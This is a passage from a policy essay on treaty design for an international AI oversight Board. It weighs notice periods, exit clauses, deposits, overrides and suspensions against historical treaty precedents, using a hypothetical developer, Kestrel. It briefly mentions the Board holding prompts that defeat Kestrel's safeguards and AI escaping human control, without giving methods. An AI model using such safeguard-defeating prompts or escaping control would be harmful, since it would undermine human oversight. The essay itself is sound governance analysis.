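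The Board could keep its own machines in several member states, hold reserve funds outside any one country's banking system, and promise to support members who come under sanctions. This would be expensive, and the machines would still need repairs and new chips. Requiring approval for every release would discourage a member government from cutting off the testers or withholding funds, but it would not deter a government outside the treaty.

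### Whether companies would obey an expensive order

Compliance rates for trade rulings are a poor guide to whether Kestrel would obey. Trade disputes usually concern a duty or subsidy that matters to one industry, and a government that loses can often delay complying or pay compensation. An order from the Board could hold back a company's most valuable product while its rivals caught up.

An average can hide this difference. Suppose a court issues 95 orders that are easy to obey and five that are very burdensome. The losing parties obey all of the easy orders but only one of the burdensome ones. The court's overall compliance rate is 96%, but its rate for burdensome orders is 20%. A Board that stopped only major releases would mostly issue burdensome orders.

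Requiring a deposit in advance could help a little. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal suggests that a deposit can secure payment almost regardless of what the loser thinks of the judges. If Kestrel had to deposit €600 million before training, the Board could collect a fine of that size without asking anybody to enforce it. But if Kestrel expected to lose €3 billion by waiting, it would still gain by releasing the model and giving up the deposit. A much larger deposit could keep smaller developers out.

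National courts offer a stronger remedy. Helfer and Slaughter believe that Europe's courts succeeded partly because private people could bring cases and domestic institutions pressed governments to comply. If the Board's order were enforceable in Kestrel's own country, a hospital association could ask a judge there to stop the release on 1 June. Directors who ignored the judge could face prison as well as a fine, so they could not treat disobedience as a business cost. This would work only while the government allowed its courts to enforce the order.

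## How the authority could be taken back

A government that no longer wants its courts to enforce the Board's orders can leave the treaty, which takes Kestrel's government twelve months. Other governments couldn't rely on a promise to obey if leaving took only a week, but a cautious government might never sign a treaty that took ten years to leave.

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) treats the choice between easy and strict terms as the central difficulty in writing an exit clause. An easy exit encourages governments to promise more, but a member that fears its partners may soon leave has less reason to spend money on complying now. If the terms are very strict and obeying becomes far more expensive than anyone expected, members with no lawful way out may simply break the treaty.

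Suppose, using invented numbers, that an order from the Board lasts twelve months. Leaving the treaty would cost Kestrel's country €4 billion in lost trade and trust, and openly defying the order as a member would cost it €8 billion. If the order costs the country €0.5 billion a month and the notice period is three months, leaving saves nine months of that cost, or €4.5 billion, which is €0.5 billion more than leaving costs. With twelve months' notice, leaving saves nothing and defiance saves only €6 billion, so the government obeys. But if the order costs €1 billion a month, defiance saves €12 billion, which is more than the €8 billion it costs.

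| Monthly cost of the order | Notice period | Net gain from leaving | Net gain from defiance | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.5 billion | 3 months | €0.5 billion | −€2 billion | Leave |
| €0.5 billion | 12 months | −€4 billion | −€2 billion | Obey |
| €1 billion | 3 months | €5 billion | €4 billion | Leave |
| €1 billion | 12 months | −€4 billion | €4 billion | Defy |

A longer notice period makes a government obey a moderately burdensome order, but if the order is very burdensome, a government that would have left lawfully may disobey it instead. Other members would usually prefer that the government leave, because a departure is public, so they know they have to protect themselves, while a government that cheats may do so in secret.

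### What states usually agree to

States do leave treaties, though not often. Helfer counted 1,547 departures from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded in that period had at least one member leave.

These figures are less reassuring for an AI treaty than they seem. Many departures are routine, as when a foreign ministry withdraws from an obsolete labour convention, and most treaties never require a sacrifice as large as holding back a member's best AI model. Helfer's count also omits threats to leave, which can win concessions for a powerful member. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, got the changes it wanted in airlines' liability, and cancelled the notice before it took effect.

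Most international agreements give governments some way out. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found that 70% of the 234 agreements in a random sample let members withdraw and 19% had an escape clause, which lets a state set aside a duty in certain situations without leaving. Only 13 had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) reports that over 80% of the economic agreements had an end date, as did just over half of the environmental ones.

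Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that governments can be serious about an agreement that has an end date, and that the end date often makes a demanding promise possible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries expected their harvests to grow. Both sides could accept the quotas because the agreement would expire and they could bargain again. By 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%, and the countries were still cooperating. Some human rights treaties, by contrast, have no end date but require little change from their members.

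*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. This fits the idea that governments bargain harder over promises they can't easily escape, although they may also choose end dates for subjects that were easier to settle anyway. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that end dates become more common as the future becomes harder to predict, and AI is among the hardest subjects to predict.

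Omitting an exit clause from a treaty doesn't stop a determined government from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the Charter has no provision for withdrawal, and returned the following year. The members then agreed to describe its departure as a pause in cooperation.

### Notice periods and the World Court

One government can take back its share of the Board's authority by leaving. All the members together can close the Board or cut its powers, and a company that agreed by contract to obey the Board can end the contract. Most of the law concerns a single government that wants to leave, and the simplest restraint on leaving is a notice period.

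The U.S. Department of State's *Letter to U.N. Secretary-General concerning Non-Applicability of Compulsory Jurisdiction* (1984) excluded disputes with Central American states from the cases that the United States allowed the International Court of Justice to hear for two years, effective immediately. The UN received it on Friday 6 April 1984, and Nicaragua sued the United States over the mining of its ports the following Monday. The United States had promised six months' notice of such a change, but it argued that it did not have to give notice because Nicaragua could have ended its own acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction without any.

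The judges disagreed, reasoning that a state may rely on limits in what its opponent has accepted but not on its opponent's freedom to quit. The United States had set its own six-month notice term and had to keep to it. The judges added that good faith would require reasonable notice even from a state that had promised none, and that three days was too short. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1984) records a vote of fifteen to one that the Court could hear the case. The dissenter, the American judge Stephen Schwebel, complained in an opinion published by the International Court of Justice (1984) that his colleagues enforced the notice term against the United States while refusing to apply another condition in the same declaration that would have helped it.

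The United States gave proper notice in October 1985, which took effect the following April. The Court could still rule in June 1986 because the case had begun while the United States accepted its authority. The notice period allowed the case to continue, but it could not make the United States obey the ruling.

A notice period can also outlast the government that wants to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would quit the Paris Agreement on climate change. As Finke explains, members could not withdraw in the agreement's first three years and then had to give a year's notice. The United States therefore left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost, and rejoined 107 days later under his successor. When Trump returned to office in 2025, only the one-year notice requirement still applied, and the country was out within about a year.

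### Leaving for stated reasons

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, allows a member to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have endangered its supreme interests. The member must describe those events to the other members and the UN Security Council three months before it leaves.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites. It blamed the inspectors' demand and a joint American and South Korean military exercise. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten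 years earlier, so its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Many other members never accepted this, and the United States still regards North Korea as a member in breach of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The condition did little to keep North Korea in its treaty, because the departing state decides for itself whether the events are extraordinary. Helfer notes that arms control treaties are generally written this way. If the AI treaty used the same words, Kestrel's government could cite the rival model due in August and nobody could overrule it. A judge could check the reasons, but then a government would need an outsider's permission to leave, and few would sign on those terms. Stated reasons are probably most useful as an opening for negotiation. If the government really fears the rival's model, the other members can offer to address it during the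 notice period. The drafters should also say plainly that if a government suspends its notice and later revives it, the full notice period starts again.

### Negotiated exit

Under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, a member that wants to leave must give notice and then has two years to negotiate terms with the others. If they reach no agreement in that time, it leaves without terms, unless every other government agrees to extend the deadline.

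British voters chose to leave the EU in June 2016 by 51.9% to 48.1%. The UK Supreme Court then ruled that ministers could not give notice of withdrawal without an Act of Parliament, so Britain did not give notice until March 2017. Britain and the EU extended the deadline three times, and Britain left on 31 January 2020, though most EU rules still applied until the end of that year. In December 2018, the European Court of Justice had ruled that Britain could cancel its notice on its own if it genuinely intended to stay. Hungary later used a similar freedom to cancel its withdrawal from the International Criminal Court.

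Brexit was slow because it involved questions that leaving an AI treaty would also raise. The Board would hold the prompts that defeat Kestrel's safeguards and details of how Kestrel trained its model. Somebody would have to decide whether the Board should return this material, destroy it or keep it for use against the next dangerous release. Kestrel's parliament might also have made the Board's orders enforceable in national courts. Helfer (2019), in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, describes it as unresolved whether treaty duties always end in domestic law when a state leaves. If they don't, Kestrel could remain bound by the Board's orders until parliament repealed the law.

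A negotiation with a deadline favours whichever side would lose less if there were no deal. In the Brexit negotiations, that was mostly the EU. A state that hosted half the world's frontier developers would be in a much stronger position against the Board than the UK was against the EU.

### Duties that outlast exit

The Energy Charter Treaty, signed in 1994, protects foreign companies that invest in energy. A company can take a government to arbitration for breaking the treaty's rules. A member can leave on one year's notice, but investments made before it leaves stay protected for another twenty years.

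Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in January 2016. The following year Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought a claim over Italy's refusal to let it produce oil off the Adriatic coast. In 2022 arbitrators awarded it about €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, not because Italy had left.

The clause gives investors a reason to trust the treaty, since they can't move an oil platform when a government changes its mind. It also let a government of the 1990s bind voters who had not yet been born. Twenty years would be far too long for an order about a single AI model, which few people may still be using after two, but a shorter period could be useful. Kestrel's country might leave the treaty but remain bound for three years by orders the Board had already issued, and for much longer by its duty to keep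 other companies' secrets. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) explains that even without such a clause, a state stays responsible for violations it committed before it left.

### When the members act together

The parties to a treaty can end it at any time if they all agree. They can also disable a court without ending the treaty that created it, as the Southern African Development Community did to its Tribunal.

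Mike Campbell, a white farmer in Zimbabwe, lost his land under a 2005 constitutional amendment that let the government take farms without paying for the land itself and barred courts from hearing objections. He brought a case to the Tribunal in Namibia, and 77 other farmers joined it. In November 2008 the judges ruled that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers a hearing, discriminated against them by race and owed them compensation. Zimbabwe refused to comply, and the Tribunal reported this to the region's heads of government, who could act against a member state.

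In August 2010, the governments of the Southern African Development Community ordered a review of its Tribunal and stopped it from taking new cases. In May 2011 they jointly declined to renew or replace the judges. The United States later emptied the WTO's Appellate Body in much the same way, though on its own. A new protocol in 2014 would have limited the Tribunal to disputes between governments, preventing farmers from bringing further cases.

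South African lawyers challenged their president's part in this, and in December 2018 the Constitutional Court held that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully and irrationally. The leaders had suspended the Tribunal without following the procedure in its founding rules for amending its powers. Zuma had also helped to take away South Africans' access to a court without asking their parliament. The judges ordered his successor to withdraw South Africa's signature from the new protocol, which he did in 2019.

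That did not reopen the Tribunal, because one country's judges cannot give orders to the other governments. The same court had helped the farmers more in 2013, when it allowed them to enforce a Tribunal costs award in South Africa. A house in Cape Town owned by Zimbabwe's government later went to auction.

The episode weakens the common assumption that collective revocation is safer than exit by one state. Requiring many governments to agree protects a court from a single angry member, but those governments may share an interest in weakening it. Zimbabwe's neighbours could expect their own citizens to sue them next. Members of an AI treaty might likewise unite against the Board once it had blocked models in several countries. National courts could slow them down if the treaty specified exactly how members may suspend the Board and their constitutions required parliament's consent.

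### When a company ends its contract

Even without a treaty, Kestrel might sign a contract that lets an independent body stop its releases. Whether Kestrel can take that power back depends on who else signed. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because the pledge was part of its own policy, but Kestrel would need the other side's agreement to change a contract.

Clothing companies accepted binding oversight for a fixed term in Bangladesh. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 brands and retailers signed a legally binding five-year agreement with trade unions. Independent inspectors could require repairs, and brands had to stop buying from factories that refused. Unions took two brands to arbitration in The Hague, accusing them of failing in their duties, and one settled for $2.3 million. Brands could not leave early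 just because an inspection was inconvenient, but each was free not to sign again when the five years ended.

A five-year contract would prevent Kestrel from withdrawing in May to escape an order about June. But an ordinary contract claim pays for losses, and the other party might lose nothing when the model goes on sale, so the contract would have to fix in advance a large sum that Kestrel would owe for a breach, or let a judge forbid the release. Kestrel could also sell the model to a company that had signed nothing, unless the contract required any buyer to accept the same terms. A developer that expected to lead the field in three years might refuse a five-year term.

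### What twelve months means in AI

How long a notice period should last depends partly on how fast AI changes. One measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimated that this horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months, 8 in twelve and 64 in twenty-four.

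The estimate is uncertain, and small differences matter a lot over two years. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR measured a doubling time of about three months (89 days) since 2024, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

| Notice period | If the horizon doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
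| 12 months | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 256 times | 64 times | 11 times |

Suppose the best models can handle a 16-hour task when Kestrel's government gives notice. If the four-month doubling trend continued, then when the notice expired a year later, the best models could handle a 128-hour task, or more than three working weeks. After two years the figure would be 1,024 hours, or about half a working year. A government that accepted a two-year notice period would be promising to obey rules about systems nobody had seen when it signed.

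But a horizon eight times longer doesn't make a model eight times as dangerous or valuable. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear goals and automatic scoring, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for many jobs. METR also warns that its tests can't measure horizons above 16 hours well, so the current pace is partly a guess. A state that left sooner also wouldn't gain a factor of eight over the states that stayed, because those states' companies would be improving too. If the treaty limited training itself, progress during the notice period would depend on how well its members obeyed.

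The calculation is therefore a reason to look at what each extra month of notice achieves, not proof that notice periods should be short. A notice period stops a government from leaving just to release a forbidden model, and for that purpose it only has to last longer than the model stays valuable. If Kestrel's model would be out of date in nine months, a twelve-month period is long enough and a twenty-four-month period adds almost nothing. Notice also gives the remaining members time to respond. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) makes both points about environmental treaties, where long notice may attract members by protecting them from a partner's sudden departure. In AI, however, the remaining members might need only as long as it takes to build a data centre.

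### A proposal for ending an AI agreement

Finke uses that figure in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which concerns an agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap the computing power used to train a model. He looked at earlier treaties on weapons, warships and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had done its job. Instead, they mostly provided for a member that wanted to leave early.

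He recommends that the agreement run for five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, which would need the members' approval. The conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A single state could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

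The four-month notice period is meant to let members withdraw in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to match them and starts building. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The period is short for a treaty, since about 72% of the 86 agreements in one earlier study required longer. Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause at all if no outsider could catch up.

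His reasoning is sound for that danger but fits the Board less well. With a four-month notice period, Kestrel's government could give notice in May and be free in September, only a month after the rival's launch, which might be soon enough to make leaving worthwhile. A treaty could set a short notice period for a state facing a new competitor outside the treaty and a long one for a state whose own company is under an order. However, a government whose company was under an order would claim to be facing a new competitor whenever it could.

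The rule for the end of the five years is also risky. A member that wants the cap to end can reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension. Developers who expect this can stockpile chips and be ready to train as soon as the cap ends. Finke recognises the danger of preparation before an expiry date, and suggests that a chosen subset of members might be enough to approve the next stage. He also considers loosening limits if no serious AI incidents occur, but points out that anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

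### Comparing the designs

A fixed term gives every government a regular chance to reconsider, which is useful because AI changes quickly. But it causes problems if silence or disagreement ends the authority. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons allowed a single extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia agreed to extend it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has now expired. If the Board needed unanimous renewal every five years, its members might go easy on large states as the vote approached. A better rule would be that the Board continues unless a majority votes to close it, and that each state can leave at the renewal date.

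Collective override would let a supermajority, perhaps 20 of the 30 governments, cancel one of the Board's orders. Governments could then correct an absurd ruling without any of them leaving. But a large bloc could also free its own companies from orders while keeping its rivals' companies bound, and governments could trade votes on AI models for votes on fishing or tariffs. The drafters could bar governments whose companies are involved from voting, and require written reasons for each override that address the Board's evidence.

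Suspending an order for a while may be enough. The UN Security Council can delay an investigation or prosecution at the International Criminal Court for twelve months, and can renew the delay. In 2002 and again in 2003, the United States got the Council to use this power to protect peacekeepers from states outside the court for a year. In 2013, African governments asked for a delay in the case against Kenya's president but got only seven of the nine votes they needed. The same rule applied in both cases, but a permanent member of the Council found it much easier to use.

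An AI treaty could instead let each government suspend an order for 30 days, for example because it needed the model to find flaws in its hospitals' networks. Although every member would have the same right, most of the power would go to the governments that have frontier developers. Kestrel could also do permanent damage within the 30 days by publishing the model's weights. Suspension should therefore allow only uses that Kestrel can later switch off, and no government should be able to suspend the same order twice.

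If duties continue after exit, a state gains nothing by leaving over a single order. But the remaining states could respond to a notice of withdrawal by pressing the Board for new orders that would outlast the departing state's membership. The continuing duties should therefore cover only orders that the Board issued before the notice arrived, and Kestrel should keep its right to appeal them.

| Design | Who could abuse it | Possible safeguard |
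|---|---|---|
| Fixed term with renewal | A state that gains from expiry and refuses to renew | The Board continues unless a majority closes it |
| Collective override by supermajority | A large bloc protecting its own companies | Interested governments can't vote, and the rest give reasons |
| Suspension of a single order | The developer's home government | One suspension per order, and no irreversible release |
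| Duties that continue after exit | Remaining members that want to punish a departure | Only orders from before the notice continue, with a right of appeal |

Under these rules, Kestrel's government could try several things in May before withdrawing. It could ask other governments to cancel the order, though it would need twenty of them because it could not vote itself. It could also suspend the order for 30 days and let hospitals in its own country use the model under supervision. If it still gave notice of withdrawal, the order would stay in force, even after the government had left, until the Board accepted a fix or an appeal succeeded. Leaving would therefore do very little to help Kestrel, but a government that had lost faith in the Board could be free of the Board's future orders within a year.
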